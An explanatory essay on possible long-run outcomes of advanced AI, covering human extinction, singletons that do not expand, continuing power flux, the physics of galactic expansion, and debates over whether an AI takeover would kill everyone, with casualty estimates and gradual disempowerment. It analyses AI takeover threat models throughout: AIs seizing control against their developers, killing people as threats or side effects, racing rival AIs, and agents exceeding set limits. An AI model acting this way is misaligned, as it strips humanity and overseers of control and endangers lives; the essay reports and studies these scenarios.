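# How the long-run future could turn out after advanced AI: human extinction, a winner that does not expand, or power that never settles

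## What are the possible endings, and how do they differ?

In one familiar picture of the long-run future, a single victor, human or machine, takes charge after advanced AI arrives and then fills the galaxy. Three other endings get less attention: humanity might die out, one actor might win but leave most of the resources within its reach untouched, or nobody might win and power might keep passing between actors with different values.

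More than one of these three endings can happen at once, because extinction concerns whether humans survive, while the other two concern who holds power and what they do with it.

### AGI, superintelligence and why they might be a turning point

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do practically all the mental work people can do. A firm could use it to do the work of a bookkeeper, a patent lawyer or a chip designer without commissioning a new system for each, and a national laboratory could use it in place of any one scientist. Some writers also include cost in the definition. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a long essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, assumes an AI that performs every task at least as well and at least as cheaply as any particular human. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any person or human organisation at nearly every task, so it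 could outperform the whole laboratory.

Advanced AI could change the course of history more than earlier inventions did, partly because software is easy to copy. Raising and training an engineer takes more than twenty years. Once developers have an AI that can do an engineer's job, they can run as many copies as they have chips and electricity for, and each copy starts with everything the original had learned.

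AI also does not age, whereas human rulers die and are succeeded by people with their own ideas. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that an institution with AGI could store an entire mind, correct copying errors digitally, and consult the same mind about new situations far in the future. An institution staffed by such minds would not need each generation to teach its purposes to the next.

AI that can do scientific work can also improve AI, and better AI speeds up research further. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a planning scenario in which a century of progress happens in a decade, with rapid growth in AI followed by rapid growth in technology and industry. Weapons, surveillance and spacecraft could change within a few years, while elections, courts and treaty negotiations would still run largely at human speed.

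### Takeover, singleton and lock-in

An AI takeover happens when AI systems gain control of the world against the wishes of the people who built them. Suppose AI runs every country's factories, communications and armed forces, then stops following orders, and nobody can make it obey. AI has then taken over, whether or not humans survive. A takeover could involve one system or many. The *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, in which researchers compared ways AI might cause an existential catastrophe, included one scenario with a single hostile system that quickly becomes capable of world domination and another with many systems that their developers had accidentally trained to seek influence.

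*What is a Singleton?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005), defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom also includes the case where all advanced cultures come to hold fundamentally the same values. Even without a central office, those values and the people holding them would together count as the agency.

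A singleton need not be oppressive or even visible. It might guarantee security and leave everything else to its inhabitants, who could pursue quite different goals. On Bostrom's definition, a government of the whole Earth is not a singleton if there are independent space colonies within reach. A singleton also doesn't require an AI takeover, since a world republic that controls its AI would be one. If rival AIs pushed humans aside and then competed with one another, that would be a takeover, but it would not create a singleton.

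*AGI and Lock-in* defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in from a certain moment if there was notable uncertainty about it before and far fewer possibilities have any real chance afterwards. Human extinction is the clearest example. A less obvious example from the essay is many independent groups sending out colonists in different directions until nobody can ever again coordinate them all. After that, there can be no overall ruler, but what each group will do remains open.

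So lock-in can fix one feature of a world and leave others free. A world might have a constitution that nobody can amend and still hold elections whose results nobody can predict. The definition covers good and bad features alike. Lock-in matters here because an outcome is an ending only if something about it lasts, whether that is a permanent ruler or the fact that power never settles. The definition leaves open how long a ruler could stay in power.

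### Three questions

We can describe an ending by whether humanity survives, whether one actor controls the world, and whether the resources beyond Earth are used.

Humanity could survive and still have little control over its future. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates biological survival from the capacity of civilisation and from meaningful human agency, meaning people's ability to shape what happens to them. It therefore lists permanent disempowerment as a different outcome from extinction. *60+ Possible Futures*, a list of scenarios brainstormed on an online forum, includes a "Zoo-keeper AI" that keeps a number of people alive and fairly undisturbed, but with little say in what happens, while it pursues its own goals. A harder case on the same list is an AI that keeps human minds only as simulations on its computers. Philosophers of mind dispute whether those simulations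 would be people, but the human species would have died out, so this report counts the scenario as extinction.

The actor in control could be a state, an alliance, a person or an AI. If no single actor is in control, the outcome depends largely on whether the division of power lasts. In a settled division, several actors each keep their own share of power and resources indefinitely. *60+ Possible Futures* describes something close to this, in which humans, robots and virtual people live side by side, trade and respect property rights, and no agent outweighs all the others combined. In continuing flux, power keeps moving among actors with different values. A bloc might dominate for a thousand years and then break up, and its territory might pass to factions that want something else. There may also be nobody left to hold power. If an engineered disease killed everyone while machines still depended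 on human maintenance, the machines would soon stop.

Earth catches less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and the Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in the galaxy, so a few mines on the Moon would not count as using the available resources. An actor might surround the Sun with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors in orbit, and go no further. It would leave nearly all of those resources unused, even though it would be immensely rich by earthly standards.

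*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* similarly treats AI takeover, the concentration of power, value lock-in and the governance of space as separate challenges. The table applies the three questions to the three neglected endings and, for comparison, to a singleton that expands and a settled division. "Open" means the ending is compatible with either answer.

| Ending | Does humanity survive? | Does one actor control the world? | Are the resources beyond Earth used? |
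|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | No | Open | Open |
| A winner that does not expand | Open | Yes | Hardly or not at all |
| Continuing flux | Open | No, and shares keep changing | Open |
| A singleton that expands | Open | Yes | Yes |
| Settled division | Open | No, but each actor keeps its share | Open |

### How the endings overlap

No row of the table answers all three questions. Extinction answers only one, which makes it compatible with every other row.

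An AI might gain control of the world, kill everyone because people might switch it off, build what it needs around the Sun, and never send a probe to another star. This outcome would count both as human extinction and as a winner that does not expand, because humanity would be dead and the one actor in control would leave almost all the resources unused. Adding the estimated chances of the two endings would therefore count it twice. If the same AI did launch probes, humanity would still be extinct, but the galaxy would look very different. LessWrong's reference page *Singleton* notes that a singleton does not have to support a civilisation and may destroy one on coming to power.

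Extinction can also occur with no winner. In one entry of *60+ Possible Futures*, many AIs with different goals compete for resources. They mostly ignore humans, who pose no great threat to them, until too little remains for people to live on. In a companion entry, some of the competing AIs care about humanity, and people survive for as long as the balance of power favours those AIs. If power never settles, survival may therefore stay in doubt, because any shift could weaken the AIs that protect people.

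A last example is the list's "Far far away AI", which finds that it can reach its goals in a distant galaxy. It departs and leaves humanity alone, interfering only when people are about to build an AI that would compete with it. It belongs with the singletons that expand, provided it can block every rival within reach, because it uses resources on a large scale elsewhere and can veto the one development that could threaten it. From Earth it might look like a winner that does not expand, since the sky nearby stays empty.

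### Earlier classifications

Several earlier schemes include some of the same endings. Bostrom's 2013 article *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* sorts existential catastrophes into four classes. An existential catastrophe is an event that ends intelligent life from Earth early or permanently ruins its prospects. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity, the stage at which its control over nature is close to the highest achievable level. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a way that is badly and permanently flawed. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects and then loses them.

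These classes are based on loss of value and reveal little about who is in charge. A lone ruler who does not expand into the galaxy and an endless contest among rivals could both be flawed realisations. A winner that does not expand produces stagnation if it halts technology early, or a flawed realisation if it develops technology fully but uses it poorly. If staying at home turned out to be good, the outcome would not be a catastrophe.

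*Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (2019), by Seth Baum and thirteen co-authors, takes a less judgemental approach. It describes four kinds of path, in which civilisation stays broadly as it is, suffers a catastrophe, goes through a radical technological transformation, or expands into space. Expansion has its own category, so this scheme captures the use of resources better than Bostrom's, but it again leaves out control. One AI ruling the solar system and a dozen AIs fighting over it would both be technological transformations, although the first might be permanent and the second might change every century.

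Miotti, of the advocacy group ControlAI, and co-authors classify expert opinion instead of outcomes. Their "dominance doctrine", a view about control, holds that the first actor to build sufficiently advanced AI will gain overwhelming superiority. Their "extinction doctrine", which covers both control and survival, holds that humanity will probably lose control of superintelligence and then die out or be permanently disempowered. Their "replacement doctrine" expects AI to automate a large share of human tasks without the fundamental transformation that the other two predict. None of the three definitions depends on what anyone does with the resources beyond Earth.

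The physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* comes closer to a full set of endings. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarizes each of its twelve scenarios in a line or two. Tegmark pays close attention to control and to how people would live under it. In "Gatekeeper", a superintelligence prevents the creation of another and otherwise interferes as little as possible. Technological progress stops for good, which is close to a winner that does not expand. "Libertarian Utopia", where property rights keep the peace between humans and machines, resembles a settled division. In "Conquerors", the AI gets rid of humanity, but the summary does not cover what it then does with the galaxy, and Tegmark leaves the wider cosmos to a separate chapter. Three of the twelve involve no superintelligence, because a surveillance state bans the research, society gives up modern technology, or humanity destroys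 itself first. None of the twelve is a world in which power keeps changing hands.

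## How hard would it be to use the resources of the galaxy?

A winner might stay at home because it prefers to or because it can't get any further. The difference affects how long the outcome lasts, since a winner that prefers to stay could change its mind. In the best-known estimate of the energy needed to expand, *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) calculated that the Sun gives off enough in about six hours to send probes to hundreds of millions of galaxies. Even if the true requirement were a million times higher, the Sun would supply it in less than 700 years. Energy is therefore unlikely to keep an advanced civilisation at home. The doubtful part of the plan is a machine that can build copies of itself from raw rock without human help, which nobody has yet made.

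### How much there is to use

The Sun emits 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about two billion times the power of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the Milky Way has about 250 billion stars, most of them dimmer than the Sun.

The expansion of space limits how far beyond the Milky Way a civilization could spread. Distant galaxies are receding, and the expansion is accelerating, so light that leaves Earth today will never reach the farthest of them. The reachable universe consists of the galaxies that a probe leaving now could still reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, puts its edge at 16.5 billion light years for anything travelling at the speed of light. This region holds less than 5% of the galaxies that astronomers can observe. According to the *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025), most of the galaxies in the Hubble Deep Field, a long-exposure photograph,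 are already beyond the edge. *A Map of the Universe* estimates that a radio signal sent now would still eventually pass about 2 × 10²¹ stars, roughly eight billion times as many as the Milky Way contains.

Ord estimates that about three galaxies become unreachable each year. On his figures, waiting a million years to set out would shrink the reachable volume by only about 0.02%, and waiting a billion years would shrink it by about a sixth. In roughly 150 billion years, only the Local Group (the Milky Way and the 54 galaxies gravitationally bound to it) would remain within reach. Ord warns that these limits may not hold if the universe's expansion does not keep accelerating.

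### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg practise what they call exploratory engineering, working out what known physics allows before anyone can build it. They assume that people will eventually be able to do deliberately anything that happens in nature, and that any task that can be performed can be automated. Living things copy themselves, so the first assumption allows for self-copying machines. The second makes the size of a project matter much less, because machines can build more machines.

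Their plan begins with Mercury, which is rich in metal and close to the Sun. Machines lay out one square kilometre of solar panels on its surface and use the power to mine rock and fling it into space. Factories turn the metal into thin mirrors and engines, which go into orbit around the Sun as the first pieces of a Dyson swarm. These collectors beam power back to Mercury for more mining. The calculation assumes that:

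- a third of the sunlight collected arrives as useful power;
- a tenth of that power goes into lifting material off the planet;
- half of Mercury's mass is suitable for collectors; and
- each batch of material takes five years to become working collectors.

On these assumptions, the machines finish dismantling Mercury in 31 years. Half its mass, spread over a sphere as wide as its orbit, would make an iron sheet half a millimetre thick.

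On the paper's inputs, the swarm's collecting area would double about every eight months, even with the five-year processing delay. Sunlight near Mercury is so strong that one square kilometre of collector could supply enough energy each year to lift the metal for more than a hundred others.

### The arithmetic of doubling

Armstrong and Sandberg treat 500 tonnes as an upper limit for the weight of a self-copying machine, based on a 1980 design by Robert Freitas. Mercury weighs 3.3 × 10²³ kilograms, about 6.6 × 10¹⁷ times as much. If the first factory weighed 500 tonnes, it and its descendants would need to double about 59 times to match the planet's mass (2⁵⁹ is about 5.8 × 10¹⁷). The time this takes would depend on the design, because different designs would grow at different rates.

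| Time per doubling | Time to reach Mercury's mass | Time for the last ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Five years | About 295 years | 50 years |
| One year | About 59 years | 10 years |
| One month | About 5 years | 10 months |

The size of the first factory hardly affects the result. A factory a thousand times heavier would save only ten doublings.

Each doubling uses about as much material as all the earlier ones combined, so 99.9% of Mercury would still be there ten doublings before the end, and half of it would be there one doubling before the end. If each doubling takes eight months, the machines would mine about 98% of the planet in the last six doublings, or four years. There would be little to see for most of the project, which is one reason a head start might matter in a race between rivals.

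Estimates of how fast an automated industry could double vary widely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a robot population could double in months if its owners reinvested the earnings. It also cites duckweed, a floating plant that can double its mass in less than 48 hours. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) treats such comparisons with living things as weak evidence about machines. It points instead to Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system, which could double in weeks if robot labour were plentiful. That design is for an economy on Earth and may not carry over to Mercury, where there are no suppliers.

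### Launching the probes and stopping them

Once the swarm exists, it can power fixed launchers, such as electromagnetic guns or lasers. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that half the energy goes into the probes' motion. Each probe carries a replicator, a machine that can land on an asteroid and build copies of itself and other equipment. They choose a replicator mass of 30 grams, reasoning that a one-gram acorn can build an oak tree. Since no one knows how to make anything like this replicator, they repeat the calculation with the 500-tonne replicator.

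Stopping is harder than starting because there is no launcher at the other end. The probe must bring its own rocket and fuel, and the fuel for the last part of the braking is extra weight during the first part. If *v* is the probe's speed, *w* is the effective speed of the rocket's exhaust and *c* is the speed of light, the relativistic rocket equation gives:

launch mass ÷ payload mass = exp[ artanh(*v*/*c*) ÷ (*w*/*c*) ]

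The exhaust speed is about 4% of light speed for a fission rocket, 8% for fusion and 57% for antimatter. The ratio of launch mass to payload grows exponentially with the speed the rocket must shed, so a small increase in speed can require a much heavier probe. To stop a 30-gram payload, a fission-powered probe must weigh about 31 tonnes at launch if it travels at half the speed of light, and 32 million tonnes if it travels at 80%. The paper therefore matches each rocket to a speed it can stop from. In the table below, the launch masses are for the 30-gram replicator, and the last two columns give the time needed to power all the launches if they used the whole swarm's power.

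| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking | Mass of each probe | Probes per galaxy | Galaxies in reach | Launch time, 30 g replicator | Launch time, 500 t replicator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Fission rocket | 35 tonnes | 2 | 116 million | 30 minutes | 938 years |
| 80% | Fusion rocket | 15 tonnes | 2 | 762 million | 6 hours | 11,400 years |
| 99% | Antimatter rocket | 5 kg | 40 | 4.1 billion | 2.3 hours | 4,390 years |
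| 99% | No main rocket | 1 kg | 40 | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes | 754 years |

Raising a probe's speed from 50% to 99% of the speed of light puts about 36 times as many galaxies within reach. A coasting probe gradually slows relative to the galaxies around it, because it keeps entering regions that are themselves moving away from Earth. The faster probe gets more than three times as far, and the number of galaxies within reach grows with the cube of the distance. The same slowing explains the last row of the table, since a probe might reach the most distant galaxies moving so slowly relative to them that it would need little braking. A probe sent to a nearby galaxy would still be moving too fast when it arrived.

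After landing, the replicator builds factories and a new swarm, which launches probes to the other stars in its galaxy. Armstrong and Sandberg expect two or three generations of replicators to be enough to get to nearly every reachable star.

### What would only slow expansion

Heat is a serious problem for the 31-year schedule. Towards the end, the swarm would beam a large share of the Sun's output at one small planet. The blog post *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* calculates that the Sun's full power would heat Mercury's surface to about 97,000 °C. The most heat-resistant material discussed in the post melts below 4,000 °C. If the machines had to slow down until the surface could radiate the heat away, the job would take decades to millennia longer. With the surface at about 1,700 °C, near the melting point of Mercury's rock and iron, the post's method gives roughly 850 years.

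The post also suggests ways round the problem, such as making lighter collectors or mining asteroids, which are spread out and so lose heat more easily. The asteroid belt has less than a hundredth of Mercury's mass, but if all of it were usable metal, it could cover the same sphere with a sheet seven thousandths of a millimetre thick, which is thicker than Armstrong and Sandberg's reflecting film. A civilisation also doesn't need a complete swarm before it sends anything out. With 1% of the swarm, the six-hour launch would take 25 days.

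Scarce materials would also cause delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that Earth has about 6.6 billion tonnes of copper, including undiscovered deposits, and rapid growth could exhaust it. Mercury offers far more of most materials. The fission probes in the table would together need about 8 billion tonnes of fuel, and at typical concentrations Mercury would hold around 20 billion tonnes of uranium-235, the isotope they burn. A shortage of some rarer element could require mining other planets or changing the design, but it seems unlikely to prevent expansion beyond the solar system.

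The swarm would need constant steering. Lacki (2025), in *Ground to Dust*, calculates that a full swarm with randomised orbits would otherwise destroy itself within about a year, as fragments from each collision smashed other collectors until only dust remained. *Dust to Dust* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about abandoned swarms. A ruler that stays at home with a swarm therefore still has to run a very large industry. However, a working civilisation could steer its collectors, and the launches take little time.

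Dust is more dangerous to faster probes. At 99% of light speed, a grain weighing about a billionth of a gram hits with the energy of a grenade. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that about one unshielded probe in 31 would survive the longest journey, so they send 40 to each galaxy. They consider dust and rocket efficiency the weakest parts of their design, and warn that ten times as much coarse dust would make it difficult to leave the Local Group. Their own formula suggests a smaller effect. The expected number of dangerous hits is proportional to distance times dust density, so with ten times the dust, 40 probes could still cover a tenth of the distance, or about 1.3 billion light years. Dust is much thicker inside the Milky Way, and launches to other galaxies might have to start from staging posts outside it.

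Dust could put the most distant galaxies out of reach, but slower probes could still reach the stars of the Milky Way. Slower probes are also much easier to stop. By the rocket equation, a fission rocket needs a launch mass only about 12 times its payload to stop from a tenth of light speed, so even the 500-tonne replicator would need a probe of only 6,300 tonnes. A complete swarm could power a million such launches in less than a minute. At that speed, a probe would reach the nearest stars in about 40 years and cross the galaxy in about a million. The difficulty of stopping fast probes is therefore a reason to travel slowly, and an AI that does not age might be willing to wait.

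### What could prevent it

Expansion would fail if no machine could survive the journey or keep copying itself far from home. Centauri Dreams' *A Metallurgist's Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes* gives reasons for pessimism about both. Over long voyages, radiation damages materials and makes them brittle, solder joints slowly change, and the repair equipment ages along with everything else. On arrival, the probe must recreate the whole chain of industry, from unrefined rock to precision parts, before it breaks down. It would have to do this without the thousands of suppliers that a modern chip factory depends on.

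Recent engineering work has not settled how hard this would be. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) treats self-replicating probes as feasible and relies on earlier work by the engineer A. Ellery, including a 2022 article that called them imminent. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (2026) is more cautious, describing off-Earth manufacturing of a limited range of products as a credible project for the next few decades. An industry that ran without people would also have to renew its own precision equipment.

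The same paper shows that the output of a small manufacturing set depends heavily on the assumptions. The set would produce 24.5 tonnes a year under the published assumptions, but 2.24 tonnes with slower printers, less sunlight and a fifth of the output rejected. If a self-copying factory's output fell by a similar proportion, its doubling time would rise from one year to eleven, and reaching Mercury's mass would take about 650 years instead of 59. During that delay, only about two thousand of the billions of reachable galaxies would become unreachable.

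Epoch AI says that almost nobody is studying how difficult such technologies would be for advanced AI, so confidence in either direction is premature. Still, there is some reason to expect success. Human industry as a whole already reproduces itself, and Armstrong and Sandberg point out that a ship carrying a crew and a factory would count as a self-copying probe, though a heavy and awkward one. An AI that had outlived humanity and kept its own mines, power stations and chip factories running would already have automated that whole industry on Earth. It would still have to make the system small enough to send and durable enough to survive the trip, but it could spend thousands of years on this and lose almost nothing by waiting.

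## Would advanced AI kill everyone?

Humanity could lose control of its future and still survive, so showing that AI is likely to take power does not prove that it will kill everyone. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) compares people who survive without power to cattle on an industrial farm, which neither understand nor influence the system that feeds them.

Extinction means that everyone dies, or that too few people survive for the species to recover. AI systems might take over and kill people, either to remove them as obstacles or as a side effect of the systems' industry. Even without a takeover, institutions might gradually stop needing people and stop providing for them. People might also use AI to wage a war or engineer a disease that left no survivors.

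### How a takeover could kill people

*Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives three reasons why people might die if AI systems seized power. Killing people might help the AIs take power or keep it. The AIs' industry might make Earth uninhabitable. The AIs might also want people dead, or altered so drastically that they might as well be dead, perhaps because humans featured so heavily in the AIs' training.

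Industrial growth could quickly make Earth uninhabitable. People now use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and Earth absorbs about 6,000 times as much from the Sun. Nearly all the energy industry uses ends up as heat, so after energy use doubled about 13 times, machines on the ground would heat the planet as much as the Sun does. The average temperature would rise by 50 °C or more. An AI that wanted to spare people would have to move its industry into space before then, or keep people in shelters.

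In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argues that an AI with no concern for people at all would harvest both the Sun and living things, since each would yield more energy than the AI spent on getting it. Extra energy early on would let the AI develop faster and reach a few more galaxies before they receded out of range. Even if it left living things alone, its Dyson swarm around the Sun would block their sunlight. People would also be a threat, because they had just built one superintelligence and could build another. Soares thinks killing them would be easier than watching them closely enough to prevent that.

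The energy in living things would give an AI only a weak motive to kill everyone. Soares recalls, without having rechecked the figure, that burning a square metre of the biosphere yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same area. If that held for the whole planet, the Sun would give off more energy in a thousandth of a second than the biosphere contains. The biosphere's energy could matter only before the AI had a working swarm of solar collectors around the Sun.

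Losing the sunlight would be much more serious. Soares expects the biosphere to freeze. Earth might instead stay warm, because collectors between it and the Sun would eventually release most of the captured energy as infrared, but plants cannot grow on infrared.

The danger of a rival AI would be greatest early on, while the AI in charge was still weak. Later, it could guard people using few resources. One participant in the discussion under Soares's post pointed out that even several superintelligent police officers per person would use little compared with what it takes to keep that person alive.

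Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares that the chance of an AI takeover killing billions of people is closer to 50% than 99%. He thought pollution and heating from rapid industrial growth were a more plausible cause of death than a Dyson swarm. His main objection was that an AI would gain very little by letting people die.

### What it would cost to spare Earth

An AI with a complete Dyson swarm could leave a gap in it for Earth's sunlight. By the time sunlight has travelled as far as Earth, it covers a sphere with a radius equal to Earth's distance from the Sun, *d*. Earth intercepts a disc of that light with its own radius, *R*. The share of the Sun's output that the AI would give up is therefore:

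π*R*² ÷ 4π*d*² = (6.4 × 10⁶ m)² ÷ [4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹ m)²] ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

This is about one part in 2.2 billion. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, uses the same figure in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. He adds that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so everyone alive needs about 800 billion watts. Growing their food would take many times more power, but still only a small part of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

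Protecting people might also delay the AI's expansion. Christiano guessed the delay would be closer to a month than a year, and Redwood Research expects it to be less than a month. Based on Ord's figures for the expansion of space, a year's delay would put about one five-billionth of the reachable universe permanently out of range.

| What the AI does for people | Approximate cost to the AI |
|---|---|
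| Leaves Earth all its sunlight | 1 part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output |
| Supplies only the energy that eight billion bodies use | 1 part in 500 trillion of the Sun's output |
| Expands one year later | 1 part in 5 billion of the reachable universe |
| Expands one month later | 1 part in 60 billion of the reachable universe |

The first two costs are fractions of a single star's output, and would be a far smaller share of the resources of an AI that owned a whole galaxy. Christiano guessed that an AI could increase its resources by between a trillionth and a billionth by killing everyone, which is broadly consistent with the table.

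Competition could make an AI lose much more by protecting people. Suppose two rival AIs are the same size, each doubles its industry every month, and they will eventually divide everything in proportion to their size. If one stops growing for a month to protect people, its rival becomes twice its size, and the AI that stopped ends up with a third of the resources instead of half. That is a far greater loss than one part in 60 billion. Christiano thinks the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover is conflict between powerful AIs, in which each has to grow fast or seize what people own. Soares doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could quickly gain a decisive advantage.

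### Would a low cost save anyone?

Even if sparing people takes few resources, an AI will do it only if it is willing to give those resources up. Let *c* be the share of its resources that an AI would lose by sparing people, and *v* the largest share it would give up to keep them alive. It spares them if *v* is greater than *c*. If the AI doesn't care about people and gains nothing by sparing them, *v* is zero, and people die however small *c* is.

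Yudkowsky illustrates this with the billionaire Bernard Arnault, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. Earth's share of the Sun's output corresponds to about $77 of that fortune. Arnault won't give a stranger $77 merely because he can easily afford it.

People might be able to pay for their sunlight by working, since two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything, a result called comparative advantage. In Yudkowsky's example, trading hot dogs for buns saves one country an hour of work out of 26 and the other five hours out of 50. But the calculation assumes that both countries continue to exist and keep what they own. It doesn't guarantee that people could earn enough to pay for the sunlight they use, just as horses could still pull carts after the car arrived but were not always worth feeding. An AI might also gain more by taking the sunlight than by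 trading for it.

Soares and Yudkowsky's argument is sound for a wholly indifferent AI. Redwood Research agrees that an AI with full control and no motive to keep people alive would probably kill them all. The disagreement is about whether an AI would really be wholly indifferent (*v* = 0).

Christiano sees many ways an AI could come to care at least slightly about the civilisation that made it. Minds acquire preferences in messy ways, and he knows of no realistic account of AI psychology that would justify confidence that an AI wouldn't care at all. A trillionth of the world economy is about $100 a year. He argues that most human societies would spend far more than that on preserving the environment or on respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

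An AI that did not care about people might still spare them because someone else did. For example, it might expect to meet aliens who would give it something in return for preserving humanity. Some theorists also propose acausal trade, in which an agent helps others it can never contact because it expects agents who reason the same way to help it in return. Soares said that one theory of acausal cooperation looked like "mumbojumbo" to him, but he accepted that an AI might store people's minds and sell them to aliens.

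Even an AI that cared a little about people might not care in a way that kept them alive. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would value something resembling humans, but he expects it to replace people with an improved imitation, much as humans who set out to preserve nature might redesign it to remove the suffering of wild animals. A reader who replied to the Redwood notes put the chance that an AI would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%, and attributed most of that chance to aliens. This reader argued that if developers had managed to make an AI care about people in the right way, it probably wouldn't have taken over.

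That reply is strongest against the hope that training will make AI really care about humans. It is weaker against Christiano's argument, because an AI could be far too unreliable to obey its developers and still slightly prefer not to kill them. Humans protect some animals when this takes little sacrifice, although nobody designed humans to do it. It is unclear whether AI would behave similarly, but the example is a reason to doubt that *v* would almost always be zero.

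An AI's slight preference for sparing people might have no effect. Redwood Research describes an AI so impatient that it sees a month's delay as a serious loss, and AIs locked in an industrial race that they cannot agree to slow down. An AI might also never act on the preference, just as large organisations seldom act on very small priorities outside their main work. A slight preference would not prevent killings during the takeover itself, when sparing people might make the AI lose. The unauthorised actions of AI agents in 2026 show that capable systems sometimes exceed the limits their developers set, but they do not show that a system able to take over would be indifferent to whether people lived.

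### Estimates of deaths after a takeover

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. They say that developers grow modern AI through training and cannot choose the goals it ends up with. A superintelligence made this way would have goals that nobody intended, and it would achieve them better by using resources that people need. They argue that people would be unable to stop it, whichever company or country built it first. They therefore call for a worldwide halt to its development, although they hope that life from Earth will eventually spread to the stars.

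Redwood Research rejects the claim that a takeover would almost certainly kill everyone, though it expects enormous numbers of deaths. Mindplex's *Sorry Mr. Yudkowsky, we'll build it and everything will be fine* instead criticises the book for barely mentioning the reviewer's favourite argument for building superintelligence. The closest passage the reviewer finds is about whether being replaced by something smarter would be a meaningful death for humanity. This objection concerns how bad extinction would be and has no bearing on how likely it is. Other critics doubt that one AI could pull so far ahead of everyone else.

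The Redwood notes are unusual in showing how they reach their estimate. They give an 85% chance that the AI would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough. Multiplying 85% by the remaining 80% gives a 68% chance that the AI has such a motive and that it is enough. Allowing for stronger motives, and for AIs that do not want rapid industrial growth, raises the 68% to about 75%. That leaves a 25% chance that industry kills a large fraction of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

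The notes add a 4% chance that the AI kills everyone because it wants people dead. If industry doesn't cause extinction, they give a further 5% chance that the takeover itself does. The total is a little under 25%, which the notes round up to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average. The expected death toll is therefore about half of everyone alive (25% + 75% × 35% ≈ 51%).

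These figures are guesses from notes that their author, Ryan Greenblatt, describes as "pretty low-effort". In the discussion under Soares's post, he first put the chance that an AI takeover would kill more than 99% of people at 50%, and later lowered it to about 20%. The notes count only deaths within 300 years of the takeover, and they treat people who agree to become computer simulations as survivors. Anyone who considers humanity extinct once no biological humans remain would need a higher estimate.

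The arguments support a substantial risk of extinction after a takeover better than they support near-certainty. Near-certainty would require confidence that almost every AI capable of taking over would lack even a slight effective reason to spare people, and nobody has yet shown that. Christiano's 50% and Redwood's 25% are estimates of different outcomes, since billions could die without humanity dying out. Both figures assume that a takeover has happened, so the overall chance of extinction also depends on how likely a takeover is.

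### Institutions that stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario in which no AI has to seize power. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to workers as pay. People earn money by working, and companies compete to sell them what they want. States need citizens to pay taxes, run the administration and serve in the army, which has often given rulers a reason to educate them and extend their rights.

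AI could remove this dependence one decision at a time. A company that replaced its staff with cheaper and faster AI would undercut one that did not, and investors would favour it. Managers who checked each decision would slow their firms down. As wages disappeared, consumers would lose influence over what firms produced. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters, and those companies could use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion. Kulveit and colleagues think this last effect would make the process hard to stop, because people would be losing economic power just when they needed political power to protect it.

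The paper calls it relative disempowerment when people remain rich but control a shrinking share of the economy. They might live on dividends or a basic income while most economic activity served purposes unrelated to them. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet their basic needs because AI-run businesses outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, or because suppliers stop making things that only humans need. If people's incomes doubled while the price of food and housing rose tenfold, they could afford only a fifth as much food and housing as before, even in a booming economy. Past governments that failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed because they relied on human labour, but an automated state might survive.

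In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such scenarios include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would counteract it. People interpret what is happening to them and organise against it. They might strike or elect governments that restrict AI, and different countries might take different paths. Jedlička expects serious social conflict to begin before the most advanced AI arrives, because people will react to the prospect of it.

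Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they give stronger reasons to think it would be difficult than to think it would fail everywhere. Timing probably matters most. A general strike can stop an economy that runs on human labour but would have little effect on one that no longer employs anyone. People could change the outcome if they resisted while firms and armies still needed them. But conflict wouldn't necessarily make them safer, since the two sides might fight over AI with weapons AI had helped develop.

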